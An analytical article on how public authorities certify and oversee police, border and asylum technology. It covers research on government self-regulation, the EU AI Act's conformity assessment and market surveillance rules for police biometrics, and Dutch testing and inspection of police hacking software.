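# Certifying Police and Border AI When the State Checks Itself

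## How the state checks its own police technology

Police forces, border guards and intelligence services use software to recognise faces, break into phones, search communications and score travellers for risk. In many countries, other parts of the state are responsible for checking these tools: inspectorates, commissioners, inspectors general, courts of audit, and data protection authorities, which regulate how organisations use personal data. In *Regulation Inside Government*, Hood, James and colleagues (1998) found that the British bodies that set standards for other public bodies and monitor them at arm's length formed a system comparable in scale to the regulation of business. That system had grown sharply over two decades while the public sector as a whole shrank.

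The European Union's 2024 AI Act gives such bodies a further task. Some of the AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities want to use will need a certificate from another public authority rather than an outside certifier. This arrangement is new, but the older bodies have a long enough record to judge it by.

### Approval, inspection and audit

Prior approval means that a tool must pass a check before anyone may use it, as when a testing office has to clear phone-hacking software before detectives install it on a suspect's phone. After-the-fact inspection looks at what officers did with a tool once they had it. For example, in *Protecting Rights from Within?*, the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar describes how American inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, reviewed the use of National Security Letters, with which investigators obtain personal records. An audit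 is broader and centres less on individual cases. Auditors sample an organisation's records and systems to check whether they meet the rules and whether the money bought anything useful, as when a court of audit examines how a ministry runs its risk-scoring software.

Auditors have long considered whether to check before or after the fact. INTOSAI, the worldwide association of national audit offices, set out its principles in 1977 and 2007, and *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013) collects them. Checking in advance can prevent damage, but it creates a great deal of work and blurs responsibility, because an agency whose approved tool goes wrong can point to the approval. If the approver also inspects the tool later, it must judge its own decision, a conflict known as self-review. INTOSAI therefore treats checking afterwards as indispensable for every audit office and lets each country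 decide whether to check beforehand as well.

Certification is a narrower form of prior approval. *Policing Police Tech* (Friedman, Heydari and colleagues, 2022), a study from New York University's Policing Project, describes it as a kind of trademark that shows buyers a product has met a standard. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Certification*, defines it as attestation by a third party. To attest is to issue a statement that a product has met set requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation* notes that this statement by itself gives no legal guarantee. A maker that vouches for its own product issues only a declaration.

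The meaning of "third party" therefore matters. The British standards body BSI distinguishes first, second and third parties, which in ordinary terms are the maker, the buyer and an outsider. When one arm of a government certifies software for another, it is formally an outsider, but its actual independence depends on what the two arms share.

A judge who issues a warrant authorises one use of a power, against a particular target and usually for a limited time, without assessing whether the software works. A certifier vouches for the tool but doesn't consider any particular suspect. A bad algorithm can therefore get a properly authorised face search wrong, and an officer can use a certified tool unlawfully. Friedman and colleagues suggest closing part of this gap by certifying products for specific uses. A certifier might have approved Baltimore's street cameras as ordinary CCTV, for example,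 but not as part of the aerial surveillance system that the city's police later built around them. In 2018, Barry Friedman had already proposed both third-party audits of police drones and a judge's permission for any unusual use, as NYU's *Who Will Police Police Drones?* (2018) records.

### Why the checker is usually another public body

The clearest reason for the state to check its own police technology is secrecy. A consumer group can't buy most police technology in a shop and test it, as it could a kettle. Friedman and colleagues consulted more than 50 people from government, industry and civil society, and heard federal agencies in particular object on national security grounds to disclosing what they use. Vendors also claimed trade secrecy. A private certifier would depend on the consent of both the agencies and the vendors. A public body can employ staff with security clearance,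 and a legislature can give it the power to demand documents and forbid the use of a technology.

That power also matters, because refusing a police force a tool is an exercise of public authority. Friedman's group found considerable distrust of a private certifier among civil rights advocates, community activists and vendors. The chief worry was industry funding, which many of those consulted warned would make conflicts of interest unavoidable. The consensus favored a public certifier. These were opinions rather than evidence of how a certifier would perform, since the United States had never had one for police technology. The group also acknowledged that a public scheme is vulnerable to elections. The Trump administration tried to end Energy Star, the government's energy-efficiency label, in 2017, and the Biden administration tried to expand it in 2021. The group noted too that people with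 the necessary technical skills are scarce.

### The doubt about the state checking itself

The body that checks police technology may answer to the same minister as the police, draw on the same budget and share their goal of reducing crime or illegal crossings. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked whether government could regulate itself and gave a pessimistic answer. For a long time, almost all the evidence on this question came from case studies.

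In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States, which do similar work under the same environmental laws. Public plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break clean-air rules and about 20 per cent more likely to be high-priority violators. Regulators were also about 20 per cent less likely to fine them for violations. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations and 29 per cent more monitoring violations than private ones.

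The explanation is political. A company can pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while the head of a public agency has to get the money from politicians. Fines on a public agency fall on the taxpayers whom the regulator serves, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the agency. The environmental regulator could hardly shut down the US Navy, for example. Agencies also have political allies. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings and court cases over its Tellico Dam, it obtained an exemption from Congress.

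The gaps in compliance between public and private facilities are modest. For clean air they are about one percentage point, and they are not statistically significant when the comparison includes every type of reportable facility. Konisky warned against simple conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities, but the regulator was always public. Their result is a reason to expect that a police force will be hard for anyone to regulate, but it doesn't show whether a private certifier would do better. A certifier can threaten to refuse a force one tool, which is far more believable than threatening to shut the force down.

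Staffing raises the same doubt on a smaller scale. Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*, borrow the sociologist Donald Black's term "relational distance" for the social and professional gap between the checker and the checked. Some governments want the gap small because they expect former insiders to understand the work and know where to look. But Black predicted that the closer the two are, the more informal and sympathetic the checker will be. Imperial China barred anyone with close relatives in the bureaucracy from the Censorate that watched it. In Britain, Hood and Scott found both patterns and some mixtures, such as an outsider heading an office full of insiders. Outsiders can also have trouble being taken seriously, and Hood and Scott give the police as an example of organisations that sometimes dismiss civilian overseers as ill-informed.

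American inspectors general provide some of the better evidence that checks inside the state can work. In her study of five of their national security reviews, Sinnar found that the strongest gave the public remarkable detail about secret practices and identified violations of law that the courts had not. But even these reviews mostly led to no remedy for the victims, no repercussions for high-level officials and no significant new limits on what agencies could do.

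Sinnar's later comparison, *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), offers a reason for the difference between offices. It separates internal advisers, who counsel an agency from within as it makes decisions, from external reviewers, who examine programmes more independently and can speak to Congress and the public. Advisers tend to make small changes to policy, and some drift towards the agency's own aims. A civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security, for example, used part of its community outreach for counterterrorism. Reviewers have a better chance of changing policy because they can bring outside pressure, which also implies that they can do less when programmes are more secret.

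Secrecy is the main argument for having a public body check police AI, but it also removes the publicity through which public checkers have had most of their effect. Requiring prior approval could avoid this problem, because an authority with the power to refuse approval does not need a scandal to stop a system, but it would have to be willing to use that power.

Kniep, Ewert and colleagues (2023), in *Towards democratic intelligence oversight*, doubt that people inside the "ring of secrecy" stay willing to scrutinise the agencies. They argue that scandals have driven most reform of intelligence oversight, and that the professionals who then staffed the new bodies came to see their work as keeping secrets and building consensus. Some helped to write expansive powers into law. Their German example supports at least their account of where the pressure for reform came from. The foreign intelligence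 service had long intercepted foreigners' communications with little independent control, and it took a lawsuit by two campaign groups and six journalists to obtain the constitutional court ruling of May 2020 that forced a new law. Other scholars judge official oversight more favourably. Loch Johnson, whom Kniep and colleagues quote and disagree with, credits the Church Committee, the US Senate's 1975 inquiry into intelligence abuses, with revolutionising American attitudes to supervision.

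### Independence, access and follow-through

Readers can often tell whether a given checker is any good by using its documents to answer three sets of questions, though arguments as general as these will not settle the matter. INTOSAI's declarations address the same questions, and the United Nations General Assembly has encouraged states to apply the declarations.

A checking body's independence depends on who appoints its head and for how long, who can dismiss that person, who sets the budget, and whether the staff expect to return to the organisation they are checking. INTOSAI concedes that state institutions "cannot be absolutely independent" because they are part of the state, so independence is always a matter of degree. It can also change quickly. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* concludes that it is largely, though not entirely, correct that the president has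 brought American inspectors general under his control.

Access determines whether the checker can read the source code, logs and training data, and whether it can run its own tests on the working system or must rely on papers the agency has prepared. Hood and Scott report the accounting scholar Michael Power's criticism that much modern auditing is ritual, in which the auditor checks an organisation's controls but never looks at the activity they govern. They note that he offered no systematic evidence, but his complaint describes what a certifier without access would be doing. A formal right of access can also fail in practice. The campaign group Public Citizen reports that the US Department of Homeland Security revoked or denied its inspector general's access to at least eight databases.

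After a finding, INTOSAI wants the audited body to reply within a fixed time and state what it has done, and the auditors to keep track themselves. To judge follow-through, it is useful to ask whether anyone can compel a correction and how many of one year's findings recur in the next. Many oversight bodies cannot compel corrections. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that inspectors general rely on published reports, criticism in Congress, bad press and referrals to law enforcement.

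### What counts as constraint

A checker constrains an agency when it changes the tool or its use, by making the agency stop using the tool, alter it, wait for it, or go without data it wanted to feed in. It does not constrain the agency when a minister notes a report, when inspectors make the same finding again a year later, or when a legislature changes the law to fit the practice, as Congress did for the Tellico Dam. A parliament may openly decide to allow a practice and attach new limits, in which case only the limits count as constraint.

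It is easier to show that a police programme changed than to show why. Baltimore's police secretly flew camera planes over the city until journalists exposed them in 2016, and the flights soon stopped. The programme later returned in a new form, which the Policing Project audited and found severely deficient. Those planes no longer fly either. The press plainly deserves the credit for the first halt. The second followed a critical audit, but that is weaker evidence of the audit's effect than it looks, because the programme already had a bad reputation.

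Some of the best results go unrecorded, because an agency that expects a refusal may not submit the tool, or may have the vendor fix it first. Axon, which makes body cameras for police, agreed not to add face recognition to them after its ethics board warned of the risks, and outsiders know this only because the advice was public. Nine board members resigned in 2022 over the company's plan for drones armed with Tasers. Testing can also influence vendors without any refusal. The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition algorithms and publishes a ranking, but certifies none of them. Vendors advertise their rankings, and researchers credit NIST's decision to measure accuracy across demographic groups with bringing that concern into commercial products.

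The pollution study used some 49,000 yearly records of power plants and hospitals, enough to try correcting statistically for undetected violations. An inspectorate of police technology may deal with only a few dozen systems, and it may have to keep its worst findings secret. If it refuses nothing in a year, the police may have submitted only sound tools, or the checker may be passing everything. Findings may rise because behaviour got worse or because inspectors finally gained access to the logs.

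## The EU AI Act and who certifies police and border AI

The AI Act borrows its method from EU product safety law, which covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale or into use, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider is responsible for this assessment. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or pays someone else to, and puts its own name on it. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. A police force that buys a face-matching product is therefore a deployer, while a force that builds and uses its own is both provider and deployer.

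Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under numbered points, and the point a system falls under largely determines who checks it. Point 1 covers biometric systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, sort them by sensitive characteristics, or infer their emotions. Point 6 covers law enforcement, including lie detectors, tools that assess the reliability of evidence, and tools that estimate whether someone will offend or become a victim. Point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control, including risk scores for travellers and software that helps officials decide asylum and visa applications.

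### Two procedures

*Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives providers of biometric systems two possible procedures. In the first, internal control, the provider checks itself and no outsider takes part. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the steps. The provider confirms that its quality management system follows the rules, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed and developed the system as the documentation describes.

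The second procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that examines the documentation and can refuse a certificate. A national notifying authority designates and monitors these bodies under the European Commission's *Article 28*.

A provider may choose between the two only if it has applied harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission can write itself when the standards are late or inadequate. If neither exists, or the provider has followed the standard only in part, it must go to a notified body. Normally it can pick any notified body. But when it intends the system for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities, the country's market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act once systems are on the market, "shall act as a notified body".

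For everything in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, including the law enforcement and migration tools, the Act prescribes internal control alone.

Public certification therefore applies to police and immigration systems only if they are biometric, and only if the provider lacks a full set of standards or chooses the stricter procedure. A vendor that follows complete standards can check its own face recognition software and sell it to the police without any authority examining it first. A police force could still require a certificate when it buys, but Article 43 doesn't oblige it to. Police biometrics go to a public certifier mainly because of the shortage of standards, so the certifier's workload may shrink as standards organisations produce more of them.

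The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other high-risk uses in Annex III without a new law from Parliament and the Council, although either can object. It has to consider how well internal control has protected people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. This power doesn't seem to cover the biometric provider's choice of procedure, since Article 43(6) is about points 2 to 8 of the annex.

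### The authority and what it can see

The European Commission's *Article 74* requires a member state to appoint its data protection authority for police, border and asylum AI, or another authority that meets the same conditions. Those conditions come from Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing. On paper, the authority's members must act with complete independence and take no instructions. They serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them early only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for office. The authority must also have its own staff and budget. For Europol, Frontex and other EU bodies, the European Data Protection Supervisor takes the role, which makes it data protection regulator, market surveillance authority and certifier at once.

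The two articles differ slightly. Article 74(8) covers border management, while Article 43 lists law enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities but not border guards. The difference may rarely matter, because many border guards belong to the police or an immigration service, but a separate border agency could argue that Article 43 doesn't cover it.

The provider first submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for design, testing and monitoring. For a face-matching system, the documentation must include signed test reports and the system's accuracy for the particular groups of people on whom police will use it. The authority can then have full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. It can also ask for more evidence or tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's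 don't satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed.

If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate for up to four years, possibly with conditions. If it fails, the authority must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. The provider must report later changes that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The authority can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the Act requires an appeal procedure.

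As a market surveillance authority, the same body can also demand the source code if it gives reasons, if it needs the code to judge conformity, and if tests based on the provider's own data and documents have proved insufficient. The certification procedure gives an ordinary notified body no express right to source code, so combining the two jobs may give a public certifier deeper access than a private one would have. How useful that access is depends on whether the authority can employ people who can read the code.

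### Judging its own certificate

Once the system is in use, the authority that certified it also enforces the rules on it. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system again. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the provider or deployer to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 79 then requires the authority to inform the relevant notified body, which for certified police biometrics is the authority itself.

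This is the self-review that INTOSAI warned auditors about. For a commercial product, a private body issues the certificate, and a public authority with no stake in it looks for faults. With a police system, the same authority does both, so when it finds a fault it may also be finding its own mistake. Members of the public can also complain to the market surveillance authority, so a person the software wrongly identified would be complaining to the body that approved it.

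The conflict is weaker when software fails because the police changed how they use it, or because the faces in new footage differ from those in the tests. Withdrawing the certificate then doesn't imply that the authority was wrong to grant it, and a certifier that already knows the system may even notice the problem sooner. Withdrawal is awkward for the authority when the system had a fault from the start that better testing would have revealed, such as a high error rate for dark-skinned women.

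Other countries offer limited help. If an authority restricts a system, it has to tell the Commission and the other member states, and they can object to the measure. If the authority wrongly leaves the system alone, the procedure never starts because there is no measure to object to.

Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies, obtain documents that providers and authorities produce under the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, now routes these requests through the market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay. The rights bodies keep any powers other laws give them to approach the police or the vendor directly. But a rights body that doubts a certificate under the AI Act must now ask the certifier for the file. In some countries the rights body and the certifier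 may be the same body, because governments have often put their data protection authority on the Article 77 list.

### Whether the independence rules for certifiers apply

The European Commission's *Article 31* requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider and its competitors. Their managers and assessors may not take part in designing, selling or using high-risk AI systems, or do anything else that could conflict with their independence of judgement, especially consultancy. The bodies must document how they protect impartiality and have permanent access to enough technical staff who know the relevant type of AI.

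The Act does not clearly specify whether these requirements bind an authority that only "acts as" a notified body. It defines a notified body as a conformity assessment body "notified in accordance with this Regulation", but a market surveillance authority gets its certifying role from Article 43, without notification. Recital 126, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, treats independence and competence as conditions that a body must meet before notification. On that reading, Article 31 sets conditions for being notified, and the public authority is never assessed against them.

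The opposite reading has support too. Acting as a notified body could naturally mean following the rules for notified bodies. Article 31 also requires liability insurance unless the member state "is itself directly responsible for the conformity assessment", which suggests that its drafters had public certifiers in mind. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because EU product laws have used much the same wording since 2008. And if all of Article 31 applied, an independent authority without a legal personality separate from the state would fail to meet the requirements of the article's first paragraph.

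It is uncertain whether Article 31 of the AI Act applies to the certifier, but this matters less in practice than the wording suggests, because the conditions for data protection authorities already protect the certifier from ministers and police chiefs. However, those conditions don't stop it from judging its own earlier decisions. The closest rule in the Act is Article 31's ban on activities that conflict with independence of judgement. Even if that ban applies, nobody has a clear duty to enforce it, because notifying authorities monitor only the bodies they have designated. A member state could solve much of this itself by separating the certifying staff from the enforcement staff and giving each group its own head.

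### Exceptions and delays

Article 2(3) excludes AI from the Act when it is used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exception depends on the purpose, whoever the user is, so in principle it can cover a police unit as well as an intelligence service. Law enforcement is hard to separate from national security, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and counter-terrorism can plausibly count as either. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this difficulty, along with other laws, may limit the effect of the exception, but that it also risks more legal uncertainty. The force that wants to use a tool is usually the first to classify its purpose, and if it chooses national security, the certifier may never hear of the tool.

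Article 46 allows use before certification. The market surveillance authority can authorise a system for a limited time while the assessment continues, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health. Recital 130 justifies this by the need for new technology to be available quickly in some emergencies. In urgent cases, police may start using the system without authorisation, provided they request it during or soon after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Discarding the results is a real sanction, but it is hard to apply to a lead that detectives have already followed up.

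Article 46 also worsens the self-review problem. The authority may grant the temporary permission only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements, and it then has to complete an assessment of whether the system meets them. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object to a permission, but the authority doesn't have to share sensitive operational data with them.

Most high-risk systems must appear in a public EU database. Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure section instead, with shortened entries that only the Commission and the national authorities for police and border AI can read. This removes the publicity that American inspectors general, for instance, have relied on.

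Under Article 78, when a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider, its technical documentation stays on its premises. The market surveillance authority can see it immediately on request, or get a copy, but only through staff with the right security clearance. The rule doesn't cover systems that police buy from a company, whose documentation goes to the certifier in the ordinary way. More generally, authorities may ask only for data that are strictly necessary and must delete them when they no longer need them. An authority that deletes data too soon after certification could lack evidence when a complaint arrives two years later.

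Existing systems get the longest delay. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a model counts as already on the market if its first unit was lawfully sold before the rules start. A company that sells one copy just before then can keep selling identical copies without certification, and police forces could buy them until 2030. AI components of the EU's large border and migration databases, such as the Schengen Information System, have until 31 December 2030 if they are in place before 2 August 2027.

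### One system, several buyers

Suppose a company finishes a face-matching system in 2028 that takes a still from a video and searches a database of faces for likely matches. A national police force wants to use it to identify suspects from street cameras.

The people on camera take no part in the search, so this is remote biometric identification under point 1. If the standards are incomplete at that time, or the company has followed only some of them, the company must apply for a certificate from the market surveillance authority, which in most countries is presumably the data protection authority. The authority examines the documents and data, tests the system if necessary, and grants or refuses the certificate. If the standards are complete and the company has applied them all, it can assess the system itself, and the authority may first learn of the system from the non-public register.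 If the company had sold the same design in 2027, the police could use it without either assessment until August 2030.

If an asylum office buys the software instead, the check may differ. If the office uses it to search faces in photographs without involving the people in them, point 1 and the police procedure still apply. But if an applicant looks into a camera at a counter while an official searches the database, the company could argue that this use isn't remote, because the Act defines remote identification as working without people's active involvement. The use would then fall under point 7, as identification in a migration setting, and the company would assess itself under internal control even if no standards existed. Simply comparing an applicant's face with their passport photograph might fall outside both points, since the Act exempts systems that only confirm a claimed identity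 from point 1, and the verification of travel documents from point 7.

If the company's certificate covered only criminal investigation, the asylum office's use would probably count as a change of purpose, for which the Act requires a new assessment. The company might again carry out that assessment itself.

When the intelligence service buys the same software for national security alone, the AI Act does not apply. The Act then requires no assessment, register entry or market surveillance, and any check must come from national rules on intelligence oversight. If the service also runs searches for ordinary police investigations, the use is no longer exclusively for national security, and the Act should apply to that part. The market surveillance authority could easily miss this, because the Act does not oblige the service to tell it that the system exists.

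The asylum office also wants a tool that scores how credible or risky a claim is. Such a tool falls under point 7, so internal control applies whatever the state of the standards. If the office builds the tool, it is the provider. It then checks its own quality management and documentation, signs the declaration of conformity and keeps the papers on its premises. The market surveillance authority can demand the papers afterwards and overrule a provider that has wrongly concluded its tool isn't high-risk, but it doesn't approve the tool before use. A tool that may help decide whether someone receives protection can therefore have a lighter check beforehand than a face-search tool.

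### The position in December 2026

None of this is in operation yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending regulation that took effect a week earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Its recitals attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The delay covers the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements and duties. Article 43 is in a different section, so it has formally applied since August, but there are no binding requirements yet for a certifier to check systems against.

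By October 2026, one harmonised standard had been published. A single standard is unlikely to cover everything from training data to cybersecurity, so for now a provider of police biometrics would still have to go to the public certifier. Whether this is still true in December 2027 depends on what the standards organisations publish by then.

Many governments have not settled who the certifier will be, though they had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine member states that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve that had partly done so, and six that had named neither. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a contact point for only eight countries, three of them provisional. These general designations seldom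 identify the body for police and border AI under Article 74(8). The table compares what six governments had done by June 2026 with the conditions for that role.

| Member state | Designated or proposed | Does it fit the police and border role? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government, Data Protection Authority and Court Administration, in law since August 2025 | The Data Protection Authority qualifies automatically |
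| Malta | Digital Innovation Authority as lead, with the Information and Data Protection Commissioner | The Commissioner qualifies automatically |
| Luxembourg | National Commission for Data Protection as main authority, in a draft law | Qualifies automatically |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities, including the Data Protection Authority, in a draft law | The Data Protection Authority qualifies, but would also be a notifying authority |
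| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency, in law since October 2025 | Doubtful, since the prime minister appoints its director |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development, by decree in 2025 | No, a minister is part of the government |

In Denmark and Malta, the data protection authority is the obvious candidate, but its place on a general list doesn't prove that it has the police and border task. The Dutch draft would give one body the most roles. The Data Protection Authority would enforce the Act, help to designate and monitor certifiers, and certify police biometrics itself, in addition to enforcing data protection law.

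The Future of Life Institute's overview lists Hungary and Italy as "clear", which may be fair for most AI systems but not for police and border systems. Hungary needs another body for this role because a government minister can't be free of government instructions. Its data protection authority would qualify, but it is also the only Hungarian body on the Article 77 list, so appointing it would leave the same institution to certify police systems, enforce the rules on them and speak for the people they affect. Formal guarantees of independence have also failed in Hungary before. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the country had broken EU law by cutting short its data protection commissioner's term. Italy could argue that its cybersecurity agency has enough autonomy, but giving the role to its data protection authority would be much easier to defend.

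### Is a public authority the right certifier?

The secrecy argument for a public certifier applies here too, since the European Commission's *Recital 167* says everyone who applies the Act should protect security interests, criminal proceedings and classified information. Data protection authorities also know the field because they already supervise how police handle personal data. This lets them compare a provider's account of a system with the records of the force that uses it.

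A better argument, I think, is that a provider of police biometrics can't shop around for an accommodating certifier, at least within one country, as an ordinary provider can when it picks its notified body. Article 43 is less clear about a vendor that sells to police forces in several countries. The vendor must declare that it has not made the same application to another certifier, but the article doesn't say which country's authority should receive it, so the vendor might start with the least demanding one.

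The secrecy argument also has a weakness. In the summer of 2026, EU lawmakers gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, responsibility for many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. Where such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is to assign the assessment to designated notified bodies. The exceptions cover systems that police and border authorities provide themselves, but don't clearly cover those a company sells to them. Article 43 still makes the national authority responsible for assessing police biometrics, and the amending regulation doesn't specify which rule prevails. If a company that makes general-purpose models sold a face-matching system to the police, a private notified body might therefore certify it.

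Expertise is a more immediate problem. The authorities know data protection law, but they also need people who can test whether a face-matching algorithm works equally well on everyone. They have a year left to hire these people, and will be competing with the companies whose systems they are to certify. An authority without them could still issue certificates, but it would be relying on the provider's own tests, which is close to what internal control already offers.

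## The Netherlands: approving police hacking software before use

In March 2019 the Dutch police came under a rule much like the one the AI Act will apply to their face-matching software. A new law, the Computer Crime Act III, allowed them to search a suspect's phone, laptop or server secretly and remotely in cases of serious crime. Under the accompanying decree, a testing service must, as a rule, approve the search software before detectives use it. The software need not involve AI, but here too one part of the state approves a tool that another part wants to use. A third part, the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, has published figures on how often that approval was given.

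Before a search, an internal committee of the prosecution service reviews the plan, an investigating judge authorises it and a prosecutor issues the order. Testing the software is a separate step.

### What approval is meant to secure

The test applies to what the decree calls technical tools, meaning applications that find data on a device, record them and send them to the police. It is meant to ensure that the data are reliable, intact and traceable, which roughly means that nobody could have changed or read them on the way and that the police can show they came from the suspect's device. The testers don't check whether the tool keeps working throughout an operation, which they regard as the police's concern, or what happens to the data once they enter police storage.

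Van Uden and van den Eeden (2022), in *De hackbevoegdheid in de praktijk*, evaluated the first two years of the hacking power for WODC, the justice ministry's research institute. They write that approval helps the police keep their methods secret, because nobody has to explain to the court how an approved tool works if the case comes to trial. The quality of the test therefore matters much more, since approval replaces an explanation that the defence could have challenged.

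The testers aim to finish within four weeks, and an approval lasts two years unless the tool changes. A tool that misses a requirement can still pass if the police adopt a substitute safeguard, which the testers write into their report as an obligation.

A prosecutor can also order the use of an untested tool when an investigation urgently needs it. The tool is normally tested afterwards. But if the prosecutor decides that the nature of the tool rules out testing, no test is required, provided the case file lists the extra safeguards the police took instead. The government expected prosecutors to waive testing only in rare cases. The AI Act's emergency exception is narrower because it only postpones the assessment.

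### Who tests and who inspects

The testing service and the Digital Intrusion Team (DIGIT), which carries out all the searches, both belonged to the National Unit of the police. In 2020, however, the service had too few people and too little expertise, and an outside research organisation, TNO, did the testing, according to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2020*. The Inspectorate's annual report on the hacking power covers the testers as well as DIGIT.

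The police service took over testing from TNO in 2021. Throughout 2021 and 2022, it had one employee available for the tests, with TNO staff on call to check that person's work. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2021* also notes that the minister set no requirements for the police service, although the decree allowed it. The minister had set requirements for TNO, and such requirements help secure the quality and capacity of a testing body.

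The testers' formal independence was weak. They worked in the same unit as the tools' users, and one minister designated the testing service, approved its test protocol, answered for the police and received the Inspectorate's reports. Yet there is little sign that the testers were lenient. In the first two years, DIGIT could hardly get a tool approved. One person at DIGIT told van Uden and van den Eeden that a long list of unapproved tools looked bad, but that the developers weren't bunglers and the testers had a different idea of what was good enough.

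TNO, an outside organisation, did the testing for most of that period, which may explain the strictness. It approved two of the three tools submitted in 2020, and the police service approved eight of ten over the next two years. These numbers are too small to prove that the police testers were more lenient, and DIGIT may have been submitting better tools by then. The Inspectorate went through the police service's decisions requirement by requirement and concluded in both years that the service had followed the procedure and that its reasoning was easy to trace, but it was concerned about the staffing.

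The Inspectorate had good access to DIGIT's work and reconstructed each search from logs, documents and interviews. In 2020 these reconstructions showed that DIGIT had entered four devices whose identifying number did not match the one in the order. The police had noticed two of these mistakes at once and collected nothing. They missed the other two and gathered data, and inspectors found those mistakes after the operations had ended. Both of those devices did turn out to belong to the suspects.

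### How often detectives used an approved tool

Detectives used the power in eight cases in 2019, and no tool received approval in the first year. The table gives the Inspectorate's figures for the next three years. The figures for the last year come from Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verslag toezicht wettelijke hackbevoegdheid politie 2022*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the police had an order to hack | 14 | 28 | 31 |
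| with an order for a tool approved beforehand | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| with an order for a tool not tested beforehand | 11 | 24 | 26 |
| with an order to search by hand, or a search by hand | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| with commercial software for entering the device | 10 | 23 | 25 |
| Tools submitted for testing | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Tools approved | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Who tested | TNO | one police employee, with TNO support | one police employee, with TNO support |

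One case can appear in several rows, and a case that ran over the new year counts in both years. Even so, cases with an untested tool outnumbered cases with an approved one by 61 to 7. The testing service approved all three tools submitted to it in 2022, but that record covers only the tools the police chose to submit, and they used others for most of their searches.

The approvals that did exist gave less assurance than the table suggests. According to a more detailed count in the 2022 report, detectives used an approved tool in only two cases that year. The inspectors could not confirm in either case that it was the tool the service had tested. The testers give each approved tool an identifying mark. In one case DIGIT had not recorded the mark when it installed and used the tool, and in the other the mark did not match.

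All the approvals also depended on substitute safeguards, some of which the Inspectorate thought were hard to carry out. For the two cases in 2022, DIGIT wrote official statements that mostly explained the safeguards and did not always account for what officers had done. When the inspectors asked, they found that some of the actions behind the statements were irrelevant or insufficient. Somebody has to check that a certificate's conditions are met in use, and here the Inspectorate did so, not the testing service.

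### Why the main tool went untested

Most of the searches targeted phones, for which DIGIT relied on a commercial product that both enters the device and collects the data. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid calls the product a "black box" for both the police and the inspectorate, since neither knows exactly how it works.

The original plan was to submit the product for testing. But suppliers of such products don't usually provide trial licences, so the police would have had to buy it first, knowing it might fail. DIGIT concluded that it was unlikely to pass. Then an urgent case came up, and the prosecution service allowed the police to use the product without prior approval. At the end of 2020, the prosecution service decided that the nature of the product ruled out testing. Under the notes to the decree, the prosecutor is expected to consult the testing service about such a decision, but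 Van Uden and van den Eeden found that the prosecutor had not done so.

Interviewees gave three reasons why the product was hard to test. First, the supplier updates it every six to eight days, and nobody can restore an earlier version. An operation lasts at least four weeks, so the police use several versions in a single case, and a test of any one version would finish after the supplier had replaced it. Second, trade secrecy kept the testers from getting a full view of how the product worked, which rules out reading its source code. The supplier also kept part of the encryption secret, although the test protocol requires the testers to see it. Third, the supplier insisted on permanent access to its product. A tester pointed out that the company could then alter the software during testing, and found it "a bit fishy" that a firm without investigative powers could reach both the system and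 the data.

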